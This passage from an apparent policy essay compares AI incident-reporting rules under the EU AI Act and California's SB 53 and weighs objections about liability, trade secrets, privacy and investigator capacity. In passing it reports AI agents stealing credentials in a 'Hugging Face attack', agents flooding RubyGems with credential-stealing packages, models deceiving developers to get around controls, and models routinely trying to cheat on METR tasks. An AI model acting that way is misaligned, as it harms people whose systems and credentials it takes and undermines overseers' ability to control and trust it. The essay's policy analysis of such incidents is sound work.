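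| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Access to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities can request logs that the provider controls |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Not part of the report, but the Commission can request information and access to the model |
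| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | None |

Article 73 comes closest to aviation's rules on preserving evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of an incident's causes. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it is weakened by the same postponement and narrow scope as the Act's logging duties.

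The main difficulty for general-purpose models is the meaning of "serious incident". The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a break-in that only copies code may not count.

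The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, although OpenAI has signed the code. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reported that attack to the EU's AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

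SB 53 has a higher threshold. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require physical harm or, for the catastrophic category, at least $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack may not meet it. They add that a developer would have to answer the hardest questions about an incident before it had to report, although reports are supposed to help the state answer those questions.

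The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the deadlines. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. The state's emergency office cannot order a technical investigation or a second report. According to METR, developers must also publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of it. A developer that promised in its framework to preserve incident logs could therefore be held to that promise.

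The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reports of observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased model weights, even if they cause no harm. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years, and the state's emergency office could compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish its findings. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) notes a new law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reports that on 1 December Governor Newsom was planning a further order to let agencies prepare new AI rules faster.

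### Objections and replies

Companies probably fear most that a report will help someone sue them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a proposal with this effect would have little chance of becoming law. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

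Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that taking part in a reporting scheme gives a company evidence that it acted responsibly. This helps a careful company but not one whose report reveals negligence. Aviation suggests a better answer, which protects the report but not the original evidence. Courts could refuse to admit what a company told the scheme, while an injured person could still demand the company's own logs. If reporting an incident also shielded those logs, companies could use the scheme to keep evidence from their victims.

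Investigators may need trade secrets such as system prompts, training data and details of safeguards, which competitors would like to see. Croxton and colleagues would let only government agencies see sensitive specifications. Arnold and Llerena want statutory protection for confidential material, like the protection American law already gives to cockpit audio. This protection should not cover the investigators' conclusions, or a company could claim that an embarrassing finding is a trade secret.

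Users' privacy matters less in some of the most serious cases. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so the agents' logs contained no customer conversations, although they did contain stolen credentials. For deployed agents, companies could preserve the full log but give investigators only the relevant parts, with names removed. SAFE's requirement to preserve credentials could create a store of working passwords that would attract thieves, so companies should cancel each credential and record which one the agent used.

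Thierer warns that broad reporting rules can produce a mass of useless information. Listing the observable events that must be reported would help, but near misses would still be hard to define. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and if every attempt counted as a near miss, an agency would spend its time sorting them. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed disclosures for only a few. Developers could also combine routine events in periodic reports. The categories would need regular revision.

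The shortage of investigators may be the hardest objection to answer, because training takes years and few people outside the AI companies have worked with their most capable models. METR's staff are among the most experienced of those few. A public body could hire such people, but it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. It would also have to choose which incidents to investigate, as the NTSB does with near misses. With a small staff, it would learn more from a few thorough inquiries each year than from a brief look at every report.
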